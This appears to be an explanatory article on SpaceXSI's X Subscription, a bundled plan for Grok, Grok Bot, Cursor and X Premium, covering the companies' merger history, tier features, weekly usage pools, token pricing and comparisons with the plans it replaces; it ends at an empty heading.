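# The X Subscription: SpaceXSI's single plan for Grok, Cursor and X Premium

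## The products and companies joined in the subscription

The X Subscription is a single monthly plan that covers the chatbot Grok, the agent Grok Bot, the code editor Cursor and the paid features of the social network X. SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), the AI unit of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, launched it on 12 October 2026 with a free tier and paid tiers at $8, $30, $100 and $200 a month. According to SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), new customers could sign up that day, and existing subscribers could keep their older plan or switch once the option reached their accounts.

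A year earlier Grok and X belonged to one company and Cursor to another, SpaceX owned neither, and Grok Bot had not come out.

### The four products

Grok is a chatbot like OpenAI's ChatGPT. The user types or speaks a request, and a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, writes the reply. Grok can also make images and video. People use it through its own apps or a tab inside X. Grok is also the name of the models themselves. Grok 4.6, for example, is a model that can also run inside Cursor.

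Most people who use Grok pay nothing for it. Grok had about 117 million monthly users in March 2026, roughly a fifth of the 550 million people on X, according to SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing (Chowdhry, *SpaceX*). Fortune (2026) counted 1.9 million paying subscribers among them, or 1.6%, compared with roughly 5% for ChatGPT in 2025. They had SuperGrok, the older paid plan for Grok alone, or its Lite or Heavy version.

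Grok Bot, an agent that works through the steps of a job on its own, came out on 11 August 2026. According to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant*, the user writes out the job in a chat window, and the agent carries it out from a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), signing in to the user's tools and moving between apps. SpaceX used it in-house for tasks including sales, marketing and expenses. The first version was a beta, open only to subscribers of SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium. Some Grok and Cursor customers therefore had access to it three days before the two businesses came under common ownership.

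Cursor is a code editor, a program for writing and changing code, with AI models attached. Its assistant dates from 2023 and at first mostly completed the next few lines. It now includes coding agents, which read a project's files, make changes across them and check the result. Local agents run on the developer's machine and cloud agents run on a remote server. Cursor's first market was professional programmers, but it also benefited from "vibe coding", in which someone describes the program they want and has the model write the code. Unlike Grok, Cursor lets users choose among models from several companies, including SpaceXSI's competitors, and this difference affects the whole plan.

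X, the social network that began as Twitter, is free to use. A paid plan adds a checkmark beside the account's name and tools for people who publish on the network, and it reduces advertising. Accounts that had the checkmark once paid nothing for it, but Musk later removed it from those that did not pay, according to the news site Newsio. At that time X Premium cost $8 a month and also let subscribers edit their posts. On 27 October 2023 X split the subscription into three levels called Basic, Premium and Premium+, according to PYMNTS's *X Launches Three Tiers of Premium Subscriptions*.

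The $30 tier of The X Subscription is called Premium, but it is different from X Premium. SpaceXSI says it includes the benefits of X Premium+, the top of X Premium's three plans, along with those of SuperGrok and Cursor Pro.

### How they came under one owner

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023. That same month he started a separate company, xAI, to build AI models. Its first product was Grok, which reached the public through X. Teslarati's *X Premium Plus subscribers will get xAI's 'Grok' AI assistant* reported Musk's announcement that X Premium Plus, then $16 a month, would include the chatbot. Grok has therefore been sold with X almost from the start, and it later got a plan of its own.

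xAI bought X in March 2025, paying in shares. SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, which brought X into the combined company. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model* cited a value of around $1.25 trillion for the combined company. SpaceX went public in June. Its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), dated 3 June, offered 555,555,555 shares.

That left Cursor, which SpaceX wanted because Grok was weak at coding, one of the few uses of AI that businesses already pay a lot for. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that SpaceX had spent months urging businesses to code with Grok while some of its own engineers were slow to adopt it. They found rival tools more effective, and some xAI staff were using Anthropic's Claude. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but adoption figures are consistent with its account. Fortune cited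 data from Ramp, which tracks businesses' use of AI, that put xAI at 3%. Musk told SpaceX staff in August that the company "must succeed on the software front", according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*.

SpaceX bought Cursor in stages. In April 2026 the two companies announced a partnership to train models together. It gave SpaceX the option either to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or to pay $10 billion in connection with the joint work, according to Crowdfund Insider's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of Cursor, Advancing AI Compute Strategy* (2026). On 16 June, within days of its listing, SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor. The price was payable entirely in SpaceX shares, according to *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), a notice from Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that acted for Cursor. The deal took effect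 on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Some accounts call the deal the purchase of Anysphere, the legal entity behind Cursor.

By then the two companies had released models together. Grok 4.5 came out in July. According to Quartz (2026), the companies had exchanged data and computing power, and the model was trained on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips. Quartz also cited Axios's judgment that the model did not beat the largest recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Grok 4.6 followed two days before the deal closed.

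Cursor was attracted by SpaceX's hardware. In its note on the sale, Cursor wrote that it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" (GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models) and could therefore offer better models at lower cost. The Next Web was less sure that the price made sense. Some businesses had begun to use free, open-source software that sends each coding task to a model that can do it cheaply, and a few claimed savings of 97%. If customers choose models this way, a company that owns its chips has a cost advantage. But those customers can also do without any particular code editor, including Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion.

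Cursor kept its name and continued making acquisitions up to the day before the sale closed. OpenAI announced on 29 August that it would stop providing models to Cursor on 12 November, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*.

### From xAI to SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI

The AI unit has had three names in 2026, and coverage of the subscription uses all of them. In April, Bloomberg still called it SpaceX's "xAI division". By the release of Grok 4.5 in July, the unit called itself SpaceXAI.

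The company's latest name change came from an exchange on X. Musk had posted "No more AI" and written that SI, for "super intelligence", was better, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI* (2026). A user then asked about renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and Musk answered on 4 October that the company would do it. He gave no date or further explanation, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The new name was in use by the launch eight days later, when the announcement's copyright line named SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC.

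Musk's only stated reason was that he preferred the term. The timing suggests that he got the preference from President Trump, who had told the United Nations General Assembly in September that American government documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thought it more accurate. On 29 September Musk attended a White House meeting on AI with Trump and other technology executives. Nothing in the exchange indicated a change in the products or the unit's work. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability, and the new name does not mean that SpaceXSI has built one.

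### What came out before the launch

Notices offering early access to the plan appeared on 28 September 2026. Two days later Bloomberg reported on an internal company document that described a joint subscription with four levels. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ summarised that report the same day in *SpaceXAI создаст общую платную подписку для чат-бота Grok и соцсети X* (2026). The Lite level would cost $8 a month and give limited access to Grok, a verified badge and fewer advertisements on X. The most expensive level, Ultra, would cost $100 and was for "power users". The summary linked the plan to Musk's wish to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI and win more corporate customers.

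Most of this held up, but the tier names changed. The $8 tier became Plus. The $100 tier is now called Super, and SpaceXSI gave the name Ultra to a new $200 tier above it. The launched plan has a free tier and four paid tiers, the same number of paid tiers as in the draft. Articles from September that mention "Ultra at $100" are describing the draft.

The larger difference is that ПРАЙМ described a subscription to Grok and X without mentioning the code editor Cursor, whereas the launched plan includes some use of Cursor's coding agents at every level, even the free one. The document may have been an early version, or the summary may have left Cursor out. An omission seems more likely, because it is hard to join two companies' accounts and billing in twelve days.

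### Tokens, list prices and outside models

Companies that sell AI measure its use in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and four tokens make about three words of ordinary English. Code also breaks up into tokens. A model uses computing power for every token it reads or writes, so a long job costs more to run than a short question.

Developers can build a model into their own software by calling it through an application programming interface (API). The API list price is the price per million tokens that the model's maker publishes for this use. It usually includes a lower rate for the tokens the model reads and a higher rate for the tokens it writes.

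Suppose a developer asks Cursor to repair a login page, and Cursor sends the model 20,000 tokens of instructions and existing code and gets 2,000 tokens back. At made-up rates of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, this call costs 9 cents, 6 for reading and 3 for writing. An agent calls the model again after each step, and forty such calls would cost $3.60.

Whether the subscription covers that bill depends on which company's model the developer used. Each paid tier of The X Subscription includes a monthly allowance of Grok use, called the shared usage pool, which the customer can use in Grok or in Cursor. The pool does not cover outside models, which Cursor offers but other companies make, such as Anthropic's Claude. SpaceXSI calls these third-party models. Customers on the $30 tier and above can use them in Cursor, paying the API list price from credit bought in advance.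 The repair in the example would use a little of the developer's monthly allowance if done with a Grok model, but would be charged on top of the subscription if done with Claude.

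## What each tier includes and how much use it allows

The five tiers differ in their features and in how much use of Grok and Cursor the price includes. The table below combines SpaceXSI's *Pricing* with the more detailed list in Cursor's *Models & Pricing*. Each paid tier includes the features of the cheaper ones.

| Tier | Price per month | AI features | Features on X | Included use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
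| Free | $0 | Limited Grok chat; limited use of Cursor's agent | Posting, replying, following | Limited |
| Plus | $8 | Grok Chat, Voice, Imagine and Build; Cursor's agent at fixed settings; access to the Grok API | Checkmark, creator tools, analytics, fewer advertisements | Base amount |
| Premium | $30 | Latest Grok models, video generation, Grok Bot, cloud coding agents, code hosting, code review; outside models at extra cost | No advertisements on most surfaces, preferred handle, higher placement of replies | 4 times Plus |
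| Super | $100 | 15-second videos in 1080p, faster replies, priority at busy times | As Premium | 15 times Plus |
| Ultra | $200 | Earliest access to new products and models | As Premium | 50 times Plus |

These prices exclude tax. A year paid upfront costs the same as ten monthly payments: $80 for Plus, $300 for Premium, $1,000 for Super and $2,000 for Ultra.

### The features at each price

Plus is mainly for people who post on X. SpaceXSI recommends it for "social creators with limited AI usage" and points new AI users to Premium. The $8 buys the checkmark, the creator tools and statistics on how posts perform. Plus subscribers also earn 6% interest on money kept in X Money, the network's payment service, if they set up direct deposit. Premium subscribers get the same rate without that condition.

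Cursor comes with Plus too, but subscribers cannot change how the models run. According to Cursor, effort is fixed at medium, so subscribers cannot have a model reason longer about a hard problem. Fast mode, which gives quicker answers but uses up the allowance sooner, is off. Grok 4.7 can take in 256,000 tokens at once, or roughly 190,000 words, although a 500,000-token version exists. Plus subscribers also cannot use outside models, even with their own API key.

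Most of the AI features, including Grok Bot, start at the Premium tier. Programmers get cloud agents, a code-hosting service called Origin, and Bugbot, which reviews code. They can also pay to use outside models such as Claude. Plus includes Imagine, Grok's picture and video generator, but SpaceXSI first mentions video at Premium, so Plus subscribers can probably make only pictures.

Customers on tiers above Premium pay mostly for a larger allowance. Super subscribers also get priority when the service is busy and can make longer or sharper videos. Ultra adds early access to new products and models. SpaceXSI suggests Super for people who use agents daily and Ultra for "power users", whom Cursor describes as people who run several agents or automations.

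In Cursor, Plus subscribers can already use Grok 4.7, the newest Grok model on Cursor's list. Premium adds control over the settings and a larger allowance. *What The X Subscription bundle means for developers* (Owen, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the newest Grok models start at the $30 tier. SpaceXSI's pricing page supports this, since it first lists "Latest Grok models" under Premium. That restriction does not apply to coding in Cursor. It may well apply in the Grok apps, but SpaceXSI does not name the models that each tier gets there.

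SpaceXSI wrote in its announcement that the higher tiers remove all advertisements from the timeline. On its pricing page, it promises ad-free scrolling on "some surfaces" for Plus subscribers and "most surfaces" for Premium subscribers. These statements can both be true because the timeline is only one part of X. Premium subscribers should expect no advertisements in the timeline but some elsewhere, though SpaceXSI does not say where. It promises nothing further about advertising for Super and Ultra, so even the $200 tier does not remove all advertisements.

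### How the shared usage pool works

The customer pays for the shared usage pool by the month, but SpaceXSI refills it every week.

Everything a Premium subscriber does with Grok and Cursor draws on one shared pool of usage. This includes questions to Grok, in its own app or in the Grok tab on X, as well as pictures and videos made with Imagine, spoken conversations, and jobs given to Grok Bot. Cursor agents use the same pool, whether they run on the subscriber's own machine or in the cloud. No product has a separate limit, so someone who never writes code can use the whole pool on video.

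SpaceXSI took over the weekly pool from SuperGrok, where it replaced separate daily limits for each Grok product in June. xAI's *FAQ*, last updated in July 2026, explained that a chat message takes little computing power, while a high-quality video or a long coding task takes far more. SpaceXSI still says that usage varies by product, but it has not published how much of the pool a chat message or a minute of video uses.

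Cursor publishes its rates for coding. Subscribers can use the pool on Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, and on Grok versions 4.5 to 4.7. Cursor calls all four "Cursor models" because it trained the Grok models jointly with SpaceXSI. It lists Grok 4.7 at $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, and Composer 2.5 at 50 cents and $2.50. Customers pay these prices only after the pool runs out, but Cursor's *Usage-based charges* gives the same rates for included use, so the same number of tokens uses much more of the pool with Grok 4.7 than with Composer 2.5.

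The forty calls in the login-page repair described earlier add up to 800,000 tokens read and 80,000 written. The job would use $2.08 of the pool with Grok 4.7 and $0.60 with Composer 2.5. Fast mode raises those figures to $4.16 and $3.60, so a subscriber who picks Composer to save money would use more of the pool with Fast mode on than with Grok at standard speed.

Real jobs often cost less than this. An agent sends much of the same code again at every call, and Cursor charges less for text the model has recently read and kept in a cache. For Grok 4.7, the cached rate is 50 cents per million tokens instead of $2. If every call after the first could read all its text from the cache, the repair would use 91 cents. Caching helps explain why customers with similar token counts can run out at different times, a complaint raised on Cursor's forum under the older plans. A reply in the thread *Why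 is my Cursor Pro usage limit much lower than other Pro* explained that Cursor measured included use by the computing cost of each request, not the raw number of tokens.

The subscription's pool doesn't cover all use. Every paid tier includes access to the Grok API, but SpaceXSI bills API calls separately at its standard rates. Other companies' models in Cursor also cost extra from the first request, except when used through Auto, a setting on Premium and above in which Cursor picks the model. On individual plans, Auto runs only in what Cursor calls Cost mode, and its requests come out of the pool whichever company's model answers them.

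Subscribers can see their remaining balance and next reset date in Cursor's settings or on Grok's usage page. Cursor's *Usage and limits* warns that unused allowance does not carry over to the next week. SpaceXSI presents the weekly refill as a protection, because one heavy day cannot use up a whole month's allowance, but it disadvantages people who work in bursts. A month has about 4.3 weeks, so a freelance programmer who codes intensively for one week each month can use at most 23% of the allowance they pay for.

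Cursor shows a notice in the editor when the pool runs out. The subscriber can then wait for the next refill, move to a higher tier or continue on credit. Upgrades take effect immediately, and downgrades take effect at the end of the billing period. Cursor says it never switches a request to a slower or weaker service because a customer is near the limit.

Subscribers buy credit in advance, and further use reduces the balance at the published rates. Automatic top-ups are off by default, so extra use stops when the credit runs out. Subscribers who turn them on can set a monthly limit, but Cursor warns that it does not enforce the limit instantly and spending can briefly exceed it. Unused credit carries over after the weekly reset and currently expires 365 days after purchase.

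According to xAI, customers who used up their SuperGrok pool could still use Grok's chat and voice within the free tier's limits. That would matter a lot to someone who uses the whole pool on code by Wednesday and still wants to ask Grok questions. On its pricing page for the new plan, SpaceXSI mentions only top-ups and waiting as options for customers who run out.

### How much use a dollar buys

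SpaceXSI states the allowances as multiples of the Plus pool. Premium includes 4 times that pool, Super 15 times and Ultra 50 times. At the monthly prices, an amount of use equal to the Plus pool costs $8 on Plus, $7.50 on Premium, $6.67 on Super and $4 on Ultra.

The first three tiers therefore give similar use per dollar. Premium gives about 7% more than Plus, Super 20% more, and Ultra twice as much. Paying by the year improves all four figures by the same 20%.

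The gap looks larger to someone deciding whether to upgrade. Going from Plus to Premium costs $22 more and adds 3 units, or $7.33 per added unit. Going from Premium to Super costs $70 more and adds 11 units, or $6.36 each. Going from Super to Ultra costs $100 more and adds 35 units, or $2.86 each. Two Super subscriptions would cost the same as one Ultra but provide 30 units instead of 50.

Dividing each tier's usage by its price slightly undervalues the cheaper tiers, because part of the $8 or $30 pays for the checkmark and other features on X. Super and Ultra are easier to compare, because the extra $100 buys only more use and early access.

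All these figures also assume that the customer uses the whole pool every week. An Ultra subscriber who uses half of it gets 25 units for $200, or 0.125 per dollar, the same as a Plus subscriber who uses the whole pool. Ultra is the best value for a programmer who keeps several agents running. Someone who buys it for an occasional large project may get no more per dollar than on Plus, while spending 25 times as much.

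### What the missing base amount hides

SpaceXSI has not published the size of the unit. SpaceXSI calls the Plus allowance "Basic" on its pricing page, and Cursor calls it "Base" in its documentation, but neither company states the amount in tokens, dollars, messages or hours. Premium includes four times as much use as Plus, but a buyer can't tell how much either includes.

If the Plus pool were worth $2.08 a week at Cursor's rates, it would cover one such login repair a week with Grok 4.7, and Ultra would cover 50. If the pool were worth $20.80, Plus would cover ten and Ultra 500. The published multiples are consistent with both values. At the lower value, a professional programmer could hardly use Plus at all, but at the higher one it might be enough for someone who codes at weekends.

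A buyer also can't work out in advance whether upgrading or buying credit is cheaper. Moving from Premium to Super adds 11 units a week, or nearly 48 a month, for $70. A customer who uses all the extra units breaks even if each is worth $1.47 at Cursor's rates. At $1 a unit, the extra units would be worth about $48 a month, so buying credit would be cheaper. At $5 a unit, they would be worth about $238.

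One clue suggests that the unit is above that threshold. In July xAI told SuperGrok customers that extra credit cost more per action than the use included in their plan. If that is also true of Plus, the $8 must buy more than $8 of use a month, which puts the unit above $1.85 a week. Heavy users would then save money by upgrading instead of buying extra credit, as xAI advised at the time. But xAI wrote this before Cursor joined the plan, and the comparison gives only a minimum for the unit.

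The older Cursor plans do not supply the missing number either. In the Cursor forum thread *Question about First-party models pool limits between Pro, Pro Plus, and Ultra*, a customer asked how the allowances for Grok and Composer compared between plans. The reply, written in the company's name, said that Cursor gave no exact multiple for that allowance and that the usage counter was the most reliable guide. The new plan at least states the multiples.

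A subscriber can estimate the base allowance after paying. Suppose a job that would cost $2.08 at Cursor's rates uses 4% of a Premium subscriber's weekly pool. That pool would be worth about $52 a week, and the Plus pool a quarter of that, or $13. Anyone could run the same test on Plus for $8 and use the multiples to work out what the more expensive tiers include. The estimate would be reliable only at the time of the test, because SpaceXSI can change the base allowance without changing the multiples it advertises. Comparing the plan with a rival's before buying is harder, because the buyer would need to know how much work each allowance covers.

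### Teams and Enterprise

Companies can buy the same tiers for their employees, except for Plus. According to Cursor's *Team Pricing*, a Teams seat costs $30, $100 or $200 a month and has the same weekly pool as the individual tier with the same name. A team can mix all three kinds of seat. A manager or accountant who only runs the account can have a free seat, which comes with no usage allowance from the team.

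For the same price per person, a team gets central billing and tools for controlling its members' use. Employees can sign in through the company's login system. Administrators can see how much each person uses, set how long Grok keeps chats and enforce Cursor's privacy mode for everyone. They can also move someone to a different seat. Cursor's *Members, Roles, and Seat Types* explains that an upgrade takes effect immediately, with a charge for the rest of the billing period.

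Colleagues on a Teams plan do not share their weekly pools. Ten Premium seats cost $300 a month and include 40 units a week in total, but each person can use only 4. If nine employees barely use Cursor and the tenth runs out on Tuesday, the tenth cannot use the others' leftover units, which expire at the end of the week. The team could move that person to a Super seat, which would raise the monthly bill to $370 and the person's weekly allowance to 15 units.

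Team members share prepaid credit. Only administrators can buy it, and they can set monthly spending limits for the whole team and for each member. Extra use stops when the credit runs out or the team reaches its limit. Teams and Enterprise customers, but not individuals, also pay a small surcharge for some outside models.

Enterprise customers negotiate their own price and get a single pool for the whole organisation, covering both Grok and Cursor. In the example of the ten employees, the heavy user could take whatever the other nine did not need from a pool of 40 units. Cursor's *Pricing and plans* also lists audit logs, payment by invoice and SCIM, a standard for adding and removing accounts automatically as staff join and leave. SpaceXSI offers these customers volume discounts, custom rate limits and a choice of where it stores their data.

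## How the prices compare with the plans it replaces

Most people who paid only for X or only for Grok can move to The X Subscription without paying more. Programmers on Cursor's two cheaper paid plans would pay $10 or $40 more a month. The table compares the old plans' monthly prices just before the launch with the nearest new tier.

| Older plan | Old price per month | Nearest new tier | New price per month |
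|---|---|---|---|
| X Basic | $3 | Plus | $8 |
| X Premium | $8 | Plus | $8 |
| X Premium+ | $40 | Premium | $30 |
| SuperGrok | $30 | Premium | $30 |
| SuperGrok Plus | $100 | Super | $100 |
| SuperGrok Heavy | $300 | Ultra | $200 |
| Cursor Pro | $20 | Premium | $30 |
| Cursor Pro+ | $60 | Super | $100 |
| Cursor Ultra | $200 | Ultra | $200 |
| Cursor Teams Standard | $40 per user | Teams, Premium seat | $30 per user |
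| Cursor Teams Premium | $120 per user | Teams, Super seat | $100 per user |

Cursor matched its own plans to the new tiers, and SpaceXSI compares SuperGrok and X Premium+ with the new Premium tier. The other matches are based on price and features.

The first three prices are what X charged on the web in July 2026. In the same month, SuperGrok cost $30 and the top Grok plan $300, according to Amplifying's *grok build*, a profile of Grok's coding tool. Enterprise DNA's *xAI added a $100/month "SuperGrok Plus" tier* reported that the company added the $100 version in August. Cursor had not changed the prices of its individual plans by 20 September, according to TokenPlans' *Changelog* (2026), a log of changes to AI coding plans.

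Sources disagree on the old price of Cursor Teams. DevTools Review's *Cursor Pricing 2026* (2026) listed a base fee of $80 a month on top of the $40 per user, but Cursor's list of its old plans shows no base fee. A team of five on Standard seats paid $200 a month without the fee, or $280 with it. Five Premium seats now cost $150 a month, so the team saves money either way.

### The $90 comparison

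SpaceXSI says the $30 Premium tier combines the benefits of three plans that used to cost a total of $90 a month. Those plans are SuperGrok at $30, Cursor Pro at $20 and X Premium+ at $40.

However, few people had a reason to pay all three prices, because X Premium+ already included SuperGrok, according to eesel AI's *xAI pricing explained*. That guide comes from a software vendor, but other sources are consistent with it. Amplifying listed the coding tool Grok Build as part of either plan. According to Cursor's *Link SuperGrok for Grok Bot*, a subscription to either plan is enough to get Grok Bot on an old Cursor account. Someone who wanted everything in SpaceXSI's comparison could therefore have bought X Premium+ and Cursor Pro for $60 a month. Premium costs half as much, which saves $30 a month instead of $60.

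The history of X Premium+ also suggests that the $90 includes the price of Grok twice. X raised the plan's price from $16 to $22 in December 2024 and to $40 in February 2025, the day after it released Grok 3, according to TheWrap's *X Increases Subscription Price 82% After Grok 3 Launch*. So a good part of the $40 was probably for Grok.

### What four kinds of subscriber would pay

Plus costs $8 a month, the same as X Premium alone, and $80 a year instead of $84. Premium subscribers would keep the checkmark and creator tools and get an allowance for Grok and Cursor, so even those who never write code have little reason to refuse. The choice is worse for X Basic subscribers, who pay $3 a month and would pay $5 more for the cheapest new paid tier. Basic lets them edit posts but doesn't include a checkmark or reduce advertisements.

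A SuperGrok subscriber would pay the same $30 for Premium and also get Cursor and the features of X Premium+. SpaceXSI says each comparable tier gives more use per dollar than the plan it replaces, which at the same price means more use in total. SuperGrok customers cannot check this because there are no published allowances to compare. They might use up the new allowance sooner if they start coding with it.

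Only Cursor Pro subscribers would pay more. Their price would rise from $20 to $30 a month, or from $192 to $300 a year if they pay annually. They would get more use of Grok and Composer in return, but Cursor Pro also includes some use of outside models such as Claude, and Premium does not. For a programmer with no interest in Grok's chatbot or X, the value of the change depends almost entirely on the extra coding use.

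A customer who pays $90 a month for all three plans saves $60 a month. *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* (Smith, 2026) describes SpaceX's aim as becoming the single line item for a customer's coding tool, chatbot and social network, and customers who already pay for all three gain the most from that. Someone who paid annually for only X Premium+ and Cursor Pro spent $587 a year and would now spend $300.

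Smaller combinations save less. SuperGrok and Cursor Pro cost $50 together, so Premium saves $20. X Premium and Cursor Pro cost $28 together, so a programmer who only wanted a checkmark on X and a code editor would pay $2 more for Premium.

### The most expensive plans

SuperGrok Heavy was already a bundle before the launch. It cost $300 a month and included X Premium+, as well as Cursor Ultra for customers who linked their accounts. The Cursor offer annoyed some people who had bought Cursor Ultra separately.

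A customer who had paid $1,920 for a year of Cursor Ultra complained on Cursor's forum in August, in the thread *The annual Ultra discount now works against the people who prepaid*. A year of Heavy cost $3,000. After subtracting about $490 for X Premium+, the customer calculated that Heavy cost only $49 a month more than Ultra and included all of Ultra as well as Grok. At X's own yearly price of $395 for Premium+, the difference would be $57 a month, but the complaint still makes sense. The customer had paid a year in advance for a product that Cursor then included in another plan, and prepaid Ultra could not be converted into any SuperGrok plan.

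The new Ultra tier goes a long way towards meeting this complaint. It costs $2,000 a year, $80 more than the old Cursor Ultra, and adds Grok and the features of X Premium+. Heavy subscribers would pay $1,000 a year less than they do now, but they cannot tell whether Ultra is as good, because SpaceXSI has not said how its Grok allowance compares with Heavy's. Most people never needed Heavy. When the $300-a-month plan came out with Grok 4, Tom's Guide's *Grok 4 just revealed a $300 a month plan* judged that only a tiny minority would get its full benefit.

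### Whether coding use has doubled

SpaceXSI says each tier includes at least twice as much coding use as the comparable Cursor plan. The promise applies only to SpaceXSI's own models, Grok and Composer. Customers cannot check it directly without knowing the size of the pools, but they can partly test it using the multiples between the tiers.

Cursor sold the old Ultra as 20 times Pro. The new Ultra gives 12.5 times as much as Premium (50 ÷ 4), so its allowance is at least double the old Ultra's only if Premium includes at least 3.2 times the old Pro allowance (2 × 20 ÷ 12.5).

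The claim is easier to meet for Super, the middle tier. DevTools Review lists the old Pro+ as giving 3 times as much as Pro, so Super has to give 6 times as much as Pro to double it. Super gives 3.75 times as much as Premium, so Premium needs to give only 1.6 times as much as Pro. For Premium to double Pro, it has to give 2 times as much. The claim holds for all three tiers only if Premium gives at least 3.2 times as much as Pro, assuming that the old and new multiples measure the same thing.

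The usage multiples for the old plans may not apply to Cursor's own models. Early in 2026, Cursor stated the included use in dollars, at $20 for Pro, $70 for Pro+ and $400 for Ultra, which matches the multiple of 20 for Ultra. Customers could spend it on any company's models. Cursor later split the allowance into one pool for its own models and another for outside models. In the forum thread *Question about First-party models pool limits between Pro, Pro Plus, and Ultra*, a reply gave no multiple for Cursor's own models but put Ultra at about 20 times Pro "for total volume". If the old Ultra had at most 12.5 times Pro's allowance for Cursor's own models, Premium would need only twice Pro's allowance for the claim to hold at every level.

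That is the simpler explanation, since a company that had more than tripled an allowance would probably advertise it. But SpaceXSI does advertise "3x more coding usage" for Teams compared with the older Cursor Teams plans. A Premium seat now has the same pool as the individual tier. If an old Standard seat likewise had the same pool as Pro, Premium would include about three times as much as Pro, close to the 3.2 that the test requires. Cursor has not said whether those two old pools were equal.

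The announcement also does not specify which allowance SpaceXSI doubled. Cursor had already doubled the allowance for its own models on the old plans in the summer of 2026. A reply in the forum thread *Now Available 2x Included Usage* said the increase had no end date and applied to Pro, Pro+, Ultra and Teams, but not to outside models. Cursor confirmed in *Will 2x first party be removed?* that the increase was permanent. The new tiers should therefore include four times the original allowance, since "the comparable Cursor plan" most naturally means the plan as customers had it in October. If SpaceXSI instead doubled the original allowance, the new tiers might offer no more than existing customers already have.

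Even a true doubling of the monthly total would not help everyone, because the old allowance refilled monthly and the new one refills weekly. The freelance programmer described earlier, who codes for one week each month, could use the entire old allowance in that week. With weekly refills, twice the monthly total would give the programmer only 46% as much for that week as before. Premium would have to include about 4.3 times as much as Pro each month to match the old amount. The new allowance is also shared with Grok, while the old one was only for Cursor.

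For people who code steadily, the doubled use makes up for the higher prices. Premium costs 50% more than Pro, so doubling the use gives a third more use per dollar. Super costs 67% more than Pro+, so the gain is 20% per dollar. Ultra gives twice the use at the same price as before. These figures support SpaceXSI's claim about use per dollar, provided that the doubling is real and the customer codes with SpaceXSI's models.

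The claim can also be used to estimate the base allowance of Plus, which is unpublished but is a quarter of Premium's. If Premium has at least twice the old Pro allowance, Plus has at least half the Pro allowance, for $8 a month instead of $20. If Premium has 3.2 times the Pro allowance, Plus has 80% of it. A light user of Cursor Pro who codes only with Grok or Composer could therefore save $12 a month by choosing Plus, if they can accept fixed settings and no cloud agents.

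### Prices in other countries and in phone apps

SpaceXSI's main price list is in US dollars. Converting those prices at the current exchange rate may not give the right amount for another country, because X set its older prices market by market. In Canada, X Premium cost 10 Canadian dollars and X Premium+ cost 56, according to iGeeksBlog's *What Is X/Twitter Premium?*. Those are 1.25 and 1.4 times the American figures, so no single exchange rate would have given both prices.

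Cursor also had a cheaper plan for India called Start, which cost 649 rupees a month including tax and covered only Cursor's own models. Cursor treats Plus, which costs $8 before tax, as the comparable new tier. If SpaceXSI charges Indian customers the American price and a dollar is worth more than about 81 rupees, Plus costs more than Start even before tax, though it adds Grok and the checkmark on X.

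The price can depend as much on how people pay as on where they live. X Premium cost about $11 a month in the iPhone and Android apps and $8 on the web, because X passed on the app stores' fees. A subscriber who has been paying in the app would save about $3 a month by taking Plus at the web price, but could have saved the same amount by buying X Premium on the web.

### Keeping an old plan or switching

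Subscribers who stay on an older plan keep its price and features, and Cursor customers can still switch between the old plans, for example from Pro to Pro+. New customers cannot buy the old Cursor plans, so a subscriber who cancels one loses the old price.

SpaceXSI's pricing page offers only the new tiers, and its announcement compares them with what a standalone plan "used to cost". Both suggest that it intends to stop selling the older SuperGrok and X Premium plans to new customers, but unlike Cursor, it has not said so.

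When a Cursor customer switches, Cursor cancels the old subscription, refunds part of the price and asks the customer to pick a new tier. The customer cannot switch back.

SpaceXSI calls the refund "prorated", which usually means that it depends on how many days are left. When people upgrade from one old Cursor plan to another, Cursor instead bases their credit on how much of their included use is left. If that rule applied here, someone who had used up the month's allowance in the first week would get little or nothing back. For X Premium subscribers, any refund is better than the normal terms, under which X gives refunds only for upgrades or where the law requires them. X sends people who subscribed through a phone app to Apple or Google for refunds.

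SpaceXSI is also making limited-time offers, shown in billing settings, to people who switch. Subscribers should compare the normal prices before accepting one, because they can't switch back when the offer ends. A Cursor Pro customer who took a few discounted months of Premium would then pay $30 a month instead of $20. People who mostly use Claude have the strongest reason to wait, since they would lose an included allowance for outside models. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) reports that Cursor's documentation put this allowance at "at least $20" until August.

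## How Claude and other outside models are charged in Cursor

No tier of The X Subscription includes an allowance for outside models such as Claude, although most of the older Cursor plans did. Customers on Premium and above pay the API list price from the first request with prepaid credit. Free and Plus customers cannot choose Claude.

Top-ups also change when people pay. On the older plans, Cursor bills for any extra use afterwards, which it calls on-demand usage. On the new plans, customers pay for credit before they use it, so a Premium subscriber with no credit cannot use Claude until they buy some.

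A subscriber can spend credit on Claude without choosing it. Cursor's agent sometimes hands part of a job to a second agent, called a subagent. Cursor warns that a subagent can use an outside model even when the menu shows Grok, Composer or Auto, and that those requests cost the list price. Subscribers can prevent this by keeping no credit in their account and leaving automatic top-ups off.

Teams and Enterprise customers pay a surcharge of 25 cents per million tokens on most outside models. Cursor exempts models that cost less than 10 cents per million cached tokens, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model.

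### What the older plans included

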